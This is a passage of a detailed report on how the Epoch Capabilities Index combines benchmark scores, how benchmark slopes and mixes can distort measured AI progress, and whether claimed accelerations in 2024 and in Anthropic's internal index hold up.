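| Index value | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Scores rise from 20% to 80% between 128.1 and 162.7 on the common scale for WeirdML, a range of about 35 points, and between 138.8 and 152.0 for ARC-AGI, a range of about 13. These ranges come from dividing the logits of 20% and 80% by each benchmark's slope.

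The slope also affects how much each benchmark counts towards a model's index value. Suppose both tests have a typical error of ten percentage points at the middle of the scale. That error corresponds to about 5 index points on WeirdML but only about 1.9 on ARC-AGI, so an ARC-AGI score gives a more precise estimate of a model's ability. Because statistical weight is proportional to the inverse square of the error, ARC-AGI counts for almost seven times as much as WeirdML for a model near 145.

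For weaker models, WeirdML counts for more than ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 125 should score about 16% on WeirdML and about 1% on ARC-AGI. At that level, WeirdML counts for about one and a half times as much, because nearly all models of that strength fail nearly all of ARC-AGI's puzzles.

Epoch AI says that the index gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal, which is sensible. But when a designer chooses tasks of similar difficulty, scores rise steeply around that difficulty, so the benchmark strongly affects the index values of models near that level and hardly affects any others. The weights therefore vary along the scale, and nobody has chosen them directly.

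### What the index inherits from benchmark designers

Epoch AI aims to include benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. *Interpreting ECI* estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so Epoch has to keep adding new ones. The paper used 38 and the *Overview* counts 41, while *Included benchmarks* lists at least 50, including newer tests such as ARC-AGI-2, Humanity's Last Exam and GDPval. Designers built many of these to test what the best models of the day could not do. The index estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks instead of relying on the designers' judgment, but it can only measure the frontier with the tests that designers have produced.

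At the other end of the scale, the index relies on scores that AI companies reported themselves for fourteen older benchmarks, such as MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Epoch acknowledges that companies may report only their best results. On other benchmarks, it reduces this problem by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. If companies published flattering results for their early models, the index would overstate how capable those models were and understate the progress since then.

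#### New benchmarks with only low scores

Ho and colleagues say they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on a new test, so most of the data lie on the flat part of the curve.

The slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI show how much this can matter. Suppose a model at 150 scores 3% on a new test. The test's difficulty is about 167 if it is as steep as ARC-AGI, or about 193 if scores rise as gradually as on WeirdML. That difference of about 27 points is roughly two years of progress at the trend Gringras and Salahshoor give, which is about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026.

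In principle, a second model with a different low score would reveal the slope. But on a test of fifty problems, scores of 2% and 4% differ by a single problem. One lucky answer would correspond to a difference of 3.4 index points at ARC-AGI's slope and 8.9 at WeirdML's.

As better models reach the middle of the curve, the program can correct its estimate of the difficulty. Until then, if Epoch has overestimated the difficulty of several new tests, the first models to do moderately well on them will get index values that are too high, and later data will bring these down. The estimates are therefore weakest in the most recent part of a trend line, which is also where people look for signs of a change of pace.

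Most pairs of neighbouring tests have many models in common, so random errors partly cancel out. But Epoch AI prioritises frontier models and has patchier results for smaller ones. Strong older models, which could link old and new tests, may never have been run on the new ones.

#### A test that counts twice

Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty gives it about double the weight, even though the questions and answers are the same. Suppose a model takes five equally informative tests. Four of the results suggest an ability of 150 and the fifth suggests 160, so the simple average is 152. Splitting the fifth test in two raises the average to 153.3. The interval around the estimate also narrows, because the program treats the two halves as separate evidence.

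This can happen without anyone splitting a test on purpose. Epoch's list includes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and CL-bench and CL-bench Life. The two benchmarks in a pair can differ greatly in difficulty, which is a good reason to include both. But a model that is unusually good at ARC-style puzzles will benefit twice, and designers who publish many versions of their benchmark will have more influence on the index than those who publish one. Using results on individual questions would help with artificial splits, as Ho and colleagues suggest, but someone would still have to decide how much puzzles should count compared with office work.

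#### Faulty answer keys

The formula assumes that a perfect model scores 100%, so errors in an answer key distort the index. If 10% of the answers in the key for a test like ARC-AGI were wrong, a perfect model would score 90%, which corresponds to an index value of about 156 on the logistic curve. A model just good enough to score 90% on a flawless version would get the same value. Other tests would raise the perfect model's estimate, but this one would keep it too low until somebody found the errors.

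### Looking for a speed-up in simulated data

One purpose of the index is to show whether progress has accelerated. To test whether it could, Ho and colleagues simulated data in which they knew the true trend. A typical simulation had 600 models and 30 benchmarks between 2020 and 2030. The models' ability rose linearly until the start of 2027, then twice as fast. The benchmarks' difficulty rose linearly at the original pace throughout. Each model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers added noise and discarded scores below 5% or above 95%.

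They then estimated abilities from the simulated scores alone and fitted two straight lines to the best models, letting the program choose the date where the lines met. They counted an acceleration if the second line was steeper by more than a set factor. With moderate noise, when the pace doubled for all models, the method found the change within two to three months of its start.

Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

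Ho and colleagues also ran simulations in which the pace of progress never changed. The method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. In its summary for general readers, Epoch AI says that the method can reliably detect a two-fold speed-up within two to three months, but doesn't mention the false alarms.

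The false-alarm rate affects how much an alarm should change our estimate. Suppose the method never misses a real doubling, and before looking at the index we put the chance that progress has just doubled at 10%. An alarm raises that chance to only 23%. With the lowest false-alarm rate it would be 44%, and with the highest 17%. Ho and colleagues reasonably conclude that an alarm is a reason to investigate and not a finding in itself.

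The simulated world was also kinder to the method than the real one, for three reasons:

- **Random testing.** A simulated model from 2021 could take a benchmark from 2026, so the data had links between distant years that real data mostly lack. There were also about 4,500 scores before the researchers discarded the extreme ones, more than three times as many as in the real table.
- **One ability.** Each simulated model had a single ability, so none was better at programming than at geography.
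- **Designers who do not react.** Difficulty kept rising at the same pace after models sped up. Real designers would probably respond with harder tests, and these would at first have only a few low scores, so their difficulties would be uncertain just when the index needed them.

The third difference is probably unimportant in the first few months. If the rate of progress doubled from 0.55 of the paper's units a year, models would be only about 0.14 units further ahead after three months. The difference would matter more for measuring a speed-up over two or three years.

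### Reasons to trust the scale

The index's main strength is that it estimates models' abilities without using their release dates. Epoch also leaves out training compute and company names. Nothing in the method pushes the abilities towards a smooth trend, yet when Ho and colleagues plotted the best models against their release dates, the points lay close to a straight line, with a slope of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

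The fitted numbers also reproduce the scores fairly well where there is enough data. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fit explains 71% of the variation between models on average, and on those with more than 40 scores it explains 81%. It explains 86.4% of the variation in the whole table, but this is less impressive because some of that variation comes from some tests being easier than others. On benchmarks with little data or mostly low scores, such as Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the fit is much less informative.

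The average pace doesn't depend on any one benchmark. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks, the median pace was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. But this doesn't rule out a bias in the collection as a whole. If the collection has too much mathematics and too little office work, as they suspect, most random subsets will too.

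Adding about 100 scores from before 2023 had a larger effect, lowering the estimated pace to 0.42 units a year. Progress may have been slower in the early years, or the sparse early data may be misleading.

They also checked whether companies' focus on particular benchmarks had inflated the results. They compared nine benchmarks on which a leading company had published a score with ten on which none had, all from 2024 or later. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about two and a half months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often gave differences at least that large (the p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37). With only nineteen benchmarks, though, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

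Another scale ranks models in much the same way as Epoch's index. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collected 923,158 records of AI agents working on tasks from 30 benchmarks and estimated abilities from results on individual tasks, using the Rasch model, in which every task has the same slope. For the 74 models on both scales, the rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was 0.85 for programming and 0.84 for mathematics.

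If abilities are roughly bell-shaped, a rank correlation of 0.84 means that the two lists rank roughly one pair of models in six in opposite orders. Some of the agreement comes from shared benchmarks, since at least seven of the 30, including SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, are also on Epoch's list.

The second scale relies on people's preferences. Chatbot Arena users vote for the better of two models' answers, and the site turns the votes into Elo ratings. Gringras and Salahshoor compared these ratings with the index for 53 models and found a rank correlation of 0.92. The ordinary correlation, which also accounts for the distances between models, was 0.93. This is stronger evidence because the votes don't depend on benchmark scores.

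There is also evidence against a single common ability. Krsteski and colleagues ranked the models separately on each benchmark and looked for common patterns in the rankings. If the benchmarks all measured one ability, a single pattern would explain most of the variation, but it explained only 25% to 33.5%. They had filled in missing results with the average rank, which makes benchmarks look less alike than they are, so the true share is probably higher. Even so, a model's rank on one benchmark is far from a reliable predictor of its rank on another.

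### Why the same order can hide different spacing

Rank correlations can show that the index orders models sensibly, but claims about the pace of progress depend on the distances between models, which rank correlations can't verify.

For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 and their squares have a rank correlation of 1, although the steps between the squares grow from 3 to 19. Their ordinary correlation is 0.97, higher than the 0.93 between the index and Chatbot Arena.

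Krsteski and colleagues fitted their data a second time, allowing each task to have its own slope, and the order of the models hardly changed (the rank correlation with the first fit was 0.99). But in the example of the five ever-steeper benchmarks, allowing slopes to differ turned a straight line into a 60% slowdown. We can't tell by comparing ranks which treatment of slopes is right.

Gringras and Salahshoor's study shows that two scales can rank models similarly but give different rates of change. On Epoch's index, the models in the median academic paper were 10.45 points behind the best available model, and the gap was growing by 4.07 points a year. On Chatbot Arena, the median gap was 94 Elo points and was growing by 29 a year. As a share of the median gap, the annual growth was 39% on the index and 31% on Arena. Arena covers fewer of the papers, which may explain part of the difference.

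The formula that converts ability into METR's time horizon is a better test of spacing, because it uses the distances between models. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Most single benchmarks explained less, with a median of 62% across the 18 that had enough data and 75% for GPQA Diamond. FrontierMath explained 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

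The relation could still be strongly curved despite the 85% fit, because a straight line explains 95% of the variation in the squares of the numbers from 1 to 10. METR's time horizons are also now on Epoch's list of benchmarks, so repeating the comparison with the current index would partly compare the horizons with themselves.

People's impressions of new models are another possible check on spacing. Many people were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But with the early data included, Ho and colleagues estimate that the later step was larger, at about 1.0 units compared with about 0.6 for the earlier one. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel smaller, and add that the estimates for older models are less reliable. Nobody has a separate measure of how far apart these models are, so either explanation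 could be right, and so could the impression that the earlier step was larger.

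## Reported accelerations and the benchmarks behind them

If scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are spaced roughly correctly, they can show when the pace of progress changed. The best-known claim of this kind is that progress at the frontier sped up in the spring of 2024 and has stayed faster since.

### A break in April 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.85. To reach back to December 2021, it relaxed two of the index's rules, admitting models from before 2023 and models with as few as three benchmark scores. That gave 149 models, of which 17 set a new record when they came out. Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to those 17 points, trying 5,000 dates for the meeting point and keeping the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024.

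Ho and colleagues had reported a similar change on their paper's own scale, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Converting units into points using GPT-5's lead of 0.84 units over the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives rates of 8.4 and 16.4 points a year. The agreement is limited confirmation because both estimates use the same method and largely the same scores.

Some of the records from Epoch's table show where the two slopes come from.

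| Model | Release | Index value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 | 82 to 110 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104 to 122 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 115 to 133 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118 to 131 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 | 125 to 134 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 140 to 144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed by convention |
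| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 152 to 158 |

Only six of the 17 records fall before the break, and four of those six date from a little over three months, between December 2021 and March 2022, when the best score rose by almost 15 points. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, it rose only 0.8 points in nearly a year. The 8 points a year is the average slope of this very uneven stretch, and the intervals for most of the models in it are more than 15 points wide. Epoch warns about the early data and says that its conclusions do not change much without them. But without the models from before 2023, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are the only records left before the break, so the slow period consists of one strong model that nobody beat by much for a year.

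Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch checked whether the improvement justified the extra parameters. On the Akaike criterion, where lower is better, the two lines score 43.6 and the single line 48.8, which favours the break by odds of about 13 to 1. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each parameter more heavily, favours the break by about 6 to 1. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the two lines scored better in 90% of the samples on the Akaike criterion and in about 80% on the Bayesian.

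These figures probably overstate the evidence for a break. They count its date as one parameter, like a slope, but choosing the best of 5,000 dates gives a program more freedom to fit noise than fitting a slope does. If we counted the date as three parameters, the Akaike odds would fall to less than 2 to 1, and the single line would score better on the Bayesian criterion. When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, a similar method still found one 38% of the time.

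The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for the ratio between the two slopes is 1.3 to 3.1.

### Whether reasoning models explain the date

Epoch says the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The first of these models, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Epoch's 90% range for the date of the break, March 2023 to August 2024, ends before o1-preview came out.

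The method may explain part of this mismatch. The two lines have to meet, so they cannot represent a sudden jump. If reasoning models raised the record by several points at once in late 2024, the best-fitting pair of lines would bend earlier to be high enough by then. The record did rise by almost six points between September and December 2024. But it had also risen by nearly six points between February and May that year, before there were any reasoning models, when Gemini 1.5 Pro overtook Claude 3 Opus.

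Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability. These include a single line, a line with a break, an exponential curve and a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. Another kind uses two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The two lines need not meet, which allows for a jump between the two groups.

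Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its error in forecasting the next six months, then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated. This is a better test than measuring how well a curve fits the data it was fitted to, which automatically favors flexible curves. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled the gaps between releases with a straight line so that a company would not seem to progress faster by splitting one improvement into many small releases.

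Progress accelerated on three of the four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index that Epoch built from mathematics benchmarks. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, built from a version of WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line forecast it best.

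Several of the accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the two lines, and Epoch says it can't estimate a precise growth rate. It also can't tell which change caused the acceleration, because within a few months companies began to use more computing power for each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning. Ge and colleagues, who gave reasoning its own S-curve, expect the gain from it to run out, but the older data can't show whether they are right.

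Later data fit a one-time speed-up better than a steady acceleration. Epoch AI's September 2026 update puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra, released in the same month as the update, scores 167. That is 17 points more than GPT-5 scored thirteen months earlier, or about 16 points a year. If the pace had kept growing as it did between early 2023 and early 2025, when it nearly doubled, the best models would have gained about 21 points a year over those thirteen months. A comparison between two models is rough, but it gives no sign of a second speed-up on the public index.

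### Steeper tests and a tilted scale

In 2026 a critic of the index offered a rival explanation, that the supply of benchmarks had changed in 2024 along with the models. Designers published many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills on which reasoning models are strongest. If the index gave more weight to those skills just as models that excelled at them arrived, it would rise faster than an index with an unchanged mix of tests.

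A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that models gain a constant 6 index points a year on tests of general knowledge and 18 on tests of reasoning. Suppose too that they are equally good at the two kinds of test when the mix changes. An index that gives reasoning a sixth of the weight rises by 8 points a year, and one that gives it three-quarters of the weight rises by 15. The change in weight alone reproduces the whole acceleration that Epoch found, even though models improve no faster on either kind of test.

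The main evidence for this account is that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have, on average, slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones in the index. The ratio rose to about two when the critic removed the penalty on extreme values from the fit. A tilt towards reasoning would produce this pattern. If recent models differ more in reasoning than in other skills, their scores on reasoning tests will spread out more than expected from their overall abilities, and the fit will reflect this partly as steeper slopes and partly as larger gaps between the models.

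But the new tests may also have steeper slopes because designers moved towards long tasks in these years. A long task whose steps must all succeed has a steeper slope than a short question, as the ten-step example showed. If so, the steeper fitted slopes are correct, and the fit accounts for them by dividing every gain in logits by the slope.

The correction works only if the slopes are accurate. If the newer tests are really twice as steep as the older ones but the index treats them as 1.5 times as steep, the same gain in logits counts for a third more ability on a new test, relative to an old one, than it should. Simply correcting that error would reduce Epoch's ratio from 1.85 to about 1.4. The true effect is probably smaller, because models with scores on both kinds of test limit how far off the estimates can be. Slopes fitted without a penalty are also noisier, so the factor of two may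 be too high.

#### What the WeirdML result can settle

The critic and Epoch each have an explanation for why progress on WeirdML did not speed up. On the rival account, WeirdML is a single set of tasks with a fairly low slope, and its mix of tests did not change in 2024 in a way that would steepen the trend.

Epoch AI points instead to the test conditions. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at that setting. Epoch adds that there is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes any break hard to detect. With so few early points, a straight line could still fit the data better even if there were a speed-up of the size seen elsewhere.

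Each explanation fits the result, so WeirdML gives little reason to prefer one. A more useful control would be a broad test from 2023 or earlier that has kept the same tasks, allows tools and is still far from saturation. Few such tests exist, and Epoch names this shortage as the main limit on its analysis.

#### What the mathematics index can settle

The mathematics index combines five sets of problems, with extra results from the website MathArena. The sets are the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, two parts of FrontierMath, and two years of a mock version of the AIME, an American school competition. Only the MATH set dates from before 2024. Epoch used results on individual questions, each with its own difficulty and slope, and gave the scale the same two anchors as its main index.

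According to the critic, the MATH problems have a slope 30% to 40% lower than that of the later sets, and the bend in the mathematics index looks smaller than the bend in the main index. If a smaller change in slope goes with a smaller bend, that would suggest the slopes cause the bend. The critic admits that they may be seeing only what the theory predicts.

The arithmetic doesn't support the argument. If the slope on the old test is 30% to 40% lower, the slopes on the new tests are about 1.4 to 1.7 times as steep. That range includes the average 1.5-fold change in the main index, so the theory predicts a bend of about that size, and a smaller bend would count slightly against the theory.

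The mathematics index contains only mathematical tests, so a shift in weight from general knowledge to reasoning can't explain its results. A narrower version of the rival account remains possible, because the mix moved from competition problems towards research problems, which may reward different skills.

The three measures that sped up are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning therefore works well. Epoch warns that skills whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much. On this view the speed-up is real but may be limited to some skills, while the critic suspects there was no speed-up even in those. The combined index alone is not enough to tell which view is right. One test would be to refit the index using only the benchmarks that existed at the start of 2024. If the bend remained for as long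 as those benchmarks still separated the best models, the changing mix of benchmarks could not be the cause.

### Whether the time horizon is independent support

METR's time horizon is the obvious second measure to check, because METR built it from its own tasks and expresses it in minutes of human work. Ho and colleagues' formula, horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58), explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For GPT-5 it gives 181 minutes, while METR's estimate at the time was 137.

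Under the formula, one doubling of the horizon corresponds to 0.188 units of ability, so an acceleration on one scale is also an acceleration on the other. At 0.352 units a year, the horizon doubles every 6.4 months, and at 0.689 units a year it doubles every 3.3 months. METR's January 2026 figures are similar, with doubling times of 196 days over the whole series since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected a flaw in its method that had inflated some recent horizons by up to 20%.

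Epoch AI also found a break in METR's earlier data, in October 2024, after which the logarithm of the horizon rose 40% faster. If the two measures were exact transformations of each other, both should have sped up by the same factor on the same date. The index sped up by 85%, and its break came six months earlier. Noise and different starting dates could explain the disagreement, since Epoch's range for the index's speedup includes 40% and METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019. The comparison therefore supports only a rough match between the two measures.

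Individual models can deviate widely from the formula. In Epoch's tables, OpenAI's o3 and the June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro are less than a point apart on the index (146.8 and 146.2), but METR measured horizons of 91 and 39 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 has about twice the horizon of GPT-5 at almost the same index value. The settings differ a little between the two sources, and METR's interval for Opus runs from under two hours to over twenty.

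The critic's more basic objection is to the makeup of METR's suite. The easiest quarter or so of the tasks are short single actions in software, and most of the rest are longer projects with many steps. If the long tasks have steeper response curves than the short ones, as a chain of steps does compared with a single step, then steady progress will look faster once models have mastered the short tasks.

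Near the middle of a response curve, a given gain in ability raises the score in proportion to the curve's slope. If models gain ability at a constant rate and the curves for long tasks are 1.4 times as steep as those for short tasks, scores climb 40% faster on the long tasks. The critic estimates that the horizon doubles with about every six percentage points of overall score. The horizon would therefore also double about 40% faster, which is the size of the break that Epoch found.

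There is some evidence that the two parts do behave differently. Claude Opus 4.6 failed a few of the short tasks. Counting these as passes should raise its estimated horizon, but instead lowers it by about a quarter. This happens because METR fits one slope to a model's results on the whole suite. Turning the short-task failures into passes makes the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The critic also observes that the raw score starts rising faster at roughly 25%, about where the short tasks run out.

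If this explanation is right, the index and the horizon agree about 2024 because both started to rely on multi-step tasks when models that were good at them arrived. The two measures would then share a distortion, so their agreement would add little evidence that progress accelerated.

The match in timing does not prove that the acceleration is an artifact of the benchmark. Companies built reasoning models to do long tasks, so a real acceleration would also begin at about the time models moved on to the longer part of the suite. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, which gives it a partial defence that the index lacks. Whatever the slopes, a model that completes half of the two-hour tasks is doing work that takes people two hours, and models reached each further doubling of that length sooner than before. It remains doubtful whether each doubling requires the same improvement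 in the model. Fitting only the long tasks would avoid joining the two parts of the suite, but models from before 2024 complete so few of those tasks that the earlier slope would be poorly known.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a small group of partners in April 2026, introduces a private version of Epoch's index. Anthropic uses it to watch for a sharp rise in the pace of progress, because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI systems doing AI research compress two years of progress into one.

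The private version applies Epoch's method to about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Anthropic calls the resulting scale the AECI, and its values aren't comparable with Epoch's. Few models have scores on both internal and public benchmarks, so the two sets of scores are only sparsely linked.

Anthropic then fits two lines to its own record-setting models and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It puts the break between the lines at each of the three models before the newest, rather than searching for the best date, and reports all three ratios, which run from 1.86 to 4.3. The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Claude Opus 4.6.

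The higher ratio depends almost entirely on the newest model, Mythos Preview. It was released only two months after Opus 4.6, so a one-point error in its value changes the later slope by about 6 points a year, and its error bars are much wider than one point.

Anthropic explains that most of its benchmarks have a difficulty below the level of Mythos Preview, so few of them can measure the model well. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 per index point, a rise in score from 95% to 97% corresponds to a gain of 5.3 index points in ability, while a rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to 0.8. Mythos Preview's whole lead over the earlier trend is 5.8 points.

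Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the strengths of Mythos Preview. It used only tests its staff already track, and it acknowledges that this is also a selection. The critic's worry about a tilted scale applies more strongly here than to the public index, because a company's internal tests are likely to follow the skills it is trying to improve.

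Anthropic ran several checks. It removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and the ratio stayed relatively stable, though the system card also says that the degree of the bend varies significantly with the data and the method. It also refitted the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. Outsiders can't repeat these checks without the internal scores. The index values appear only as points on a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant, uses values read off the plot.

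Anthropic accepts that its trajectory bent upwards but denies that AI systems caused the bend. Its main evidence is interviews in which the people responsible for the gains attributed them to human research, done without significant help from the models of the time. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculates that this less than doubles the pace of overall progress, because experiments also need computing power. It concedes that it can't publish the most direct evidence, the details of the research behind the gains.

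#### What later models did to the trend

Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, was only about one point above the trend through Opus 4.6, a difference within the error bars. That trend rises about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview's 5.8-point lead equals about five months of progress. One unusually large model could produce a lead of that size without any lasting change of pace.

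Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratio, however, because Anthropic calculates the ratio only from models that set a new record. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3, and Anthropic reported that it also left the ratios unchanged. The rule makes sense for a measure of the frontier, but if a single model scores far above the rest, the ratio stays high until a later model breaks the record, even if everything released in between lies on the old trend.

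The benchmark sets behind these values also change from card to card. Anthropic used 11 evaluations to place Opus 4.8 on the index, compared with 25 for earlier launches. It refits the whole index each time, so a model's value can change between editions.

Anthropic estimates that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scores 162.1 points (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3), and describes it as statistically indistinguishable from Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3. It is the first Opus model to score above the trend, which only the larger Mythos models had done before. Anthropic doesn't interpret this as a further change in slope, but it calls the evidence inconclusive and says it will keep comparing new models with the trend.

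## Studies that test the links between benchmarks

The disputes over April 2024 and over Claude Mythos Preview both depend on how well scores on older benchmarks link to scores on newer ones. Three studies from 2026 examine such links directly. School testing has a longer record of them, because testers have been linking the tests for successive grades since the 1920s.

### Two bridges of six and seven models

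Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to forecast AI milestones from public data and found that the data could not support the forecast. His preprint covers 62 AI systems and evidence up to 12 August 2026. For two pairs of tests, he fitted a straight line that predicts a model's score on the newer test from its score on the older one. A slope of 1 means that the newer test shifts every model's score by the same amount. A slope above 1 means that it spreads the scores further apart, so a trend that crosses from the older test to the newer one will seem to speed up.

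One pair is versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's task suite, which have seven models in common. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of time horizons on the new suite against those on the old is 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), and it stays between 1.126 and 1.275 when Costa leaves out any one model. At a slope of 1.206, a doubling of the time horizon on the old suite corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. This roughly matches METR's own figures, since its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it changed suites, and dividing 165 by 1.206 gives 137.

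The other pair is MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, which have six models in common. For this pair, the slope depends on how Costa expresses the scores.

| Form of the scores | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Logits | 0.976 |
| Probits (the same idea, based on the bell curve) | 1.043 |
| Raw percentages | 1.312 |
| Logarithms of the percentages | 1.984 |

Whether MMLU-Pro seems to widen the gaps between models depends on the scale used. Suppose two models score 70% and 80% on MMLU, and 43% and 56% on MMLU-Pro. In percentage points, the gap grows from 10 to 13, a ratio of 1.3. In logits, it barely changes, from 0.54 to 0.52, a ratio of 0.97. The better model's score is 14% higher on MMLU and 30% higher on MMLU-Pro, so the gap between the logarithms of the scores grows by a factor of 1.98.

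Costa doesn't think that a floor and a ceiling on scores are enough to make the logit the correct choice. He also treats MMLU and MMLU-Pro as a stress test, since MMLU-Pro changed the questions, the number of answer options and the amount of reasoning required.

With so few models, these tests can detect only large distortions. The interval around the METR slope implies a standard error of about 0.07. With seven models, the slope has to differ from 1 by about 3.5 standard errors, or 0.25, for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The MMLU bridge has nearly the same limit. With 31 models as noisy and as spread out as METR's seven, the standard error would halve. The noise would also be estimated more precisely, so a difference of 2.9 standard errors, or 0.10, would be enough. For the MMLU pair, Costa calculates that 23 models would be enough.

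A limit of 25% is high. In the example of five ever-steeper benchmarks, an increase in steepness of about 25% from each benchmark to the next was enough to make a 60% slowdown look like a straight line. Bridges of this size would usually miss an increase of only 10% from each benchmark to the next, but by the fifth benchmark it would make a stacked chart overstate the pace by 46% relative to the first.

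The MMLU result on logits is therefore weak evidence that the distances stayed the same. The interval for its slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so MMLU-Pro could be anywhere from 21% less steep than MMLU to 16% steeper. If the true slope were 0.976, the test would detect a difference from 1 about 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% of the time it would report one if the true slope were exactly 1. Costa also treats the older scores as exact. Noise in them would pull the fitted slope towards zero, so the true slope may be slightly higher.

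### Anchor benchmarks and a test for drift

A common scale can use many more models than these bridges. Zhu (2026) built one in *The Price of Intelligence* to measure how fast AI gets cheaper at constant quality, using 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. He used the same logistic curve as Ho and colleagues but fitted it to the logits of the scores. To set the units, he gave GPQA Diamond a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0.

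Ho and colleagues fit all their benchmarks at once, whereas Zhu first fits ten anchor benchmarks by themselves and then holds their slopes and difficulties fixed while he estimates everything else. An anchor needs at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024, and later models' scores on it must still be well spread out. Fitting the anchors first stops recent benchmarks with few results from distorting the part of the scale that connects the two periods. However, any fault in an anchor affects the whole scale. Companies' own reports also supply 40% of the anchors' scores, compared with 19% for the other benchmarks.

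Zhu therefore checked whether the anchors drift, meaning that newer and older models of the same ability score differently on them. School testers use the same kind of check to find questions that are unfair to one group of pupils. His main test, which he registered in advance, compares models released before and after each benchmark's publication, since only the later ones could have trained on its questions. The test was impossible for seven of the ten anchors because almost no model in the data was older than the benchmark.

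A back-up test compared models by calendar year of release, with a correction for the flattening of scores near the ceiling. It flagged six of the nine anchors it could check: MMLU, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and a set of school science questions. Fewer than one flag would be expected by chance. The main test flagged all three anchors it could check, which were WeirdML, a mock AIME competition and METR's time horizons. The hardest level of MATH was the one anchor that neither test flagged, and only the back-up test could check it.

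These results are consistent with leaked questions but don't prove a leak because, as Zhu points out, models from different years differ in more than their exposure to the benchmarks. If reasoning training made newer models better at science questions than their general ability would suggest, GPQA Diamond would drift even without a leak. The cause hardly matters for a trend line, because the benchmark that sets its unit would work differently in the two eras either way.

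Zhu then refitted the scale without the six flagged anchors. The order of the 496 models he compared hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the price trend did change. His price index compares the cost of models of equal ability from month to month, so it depends on the distances between models on the scale, not just on their order. The table gives the yearly fall in price from January 2025 to July 2026 under three ways of handling errors in the ability estimates.

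| Handling of errors in ability | All ten anchors | Without the six flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 59% | 32% |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the typical value | 53% | 30% |
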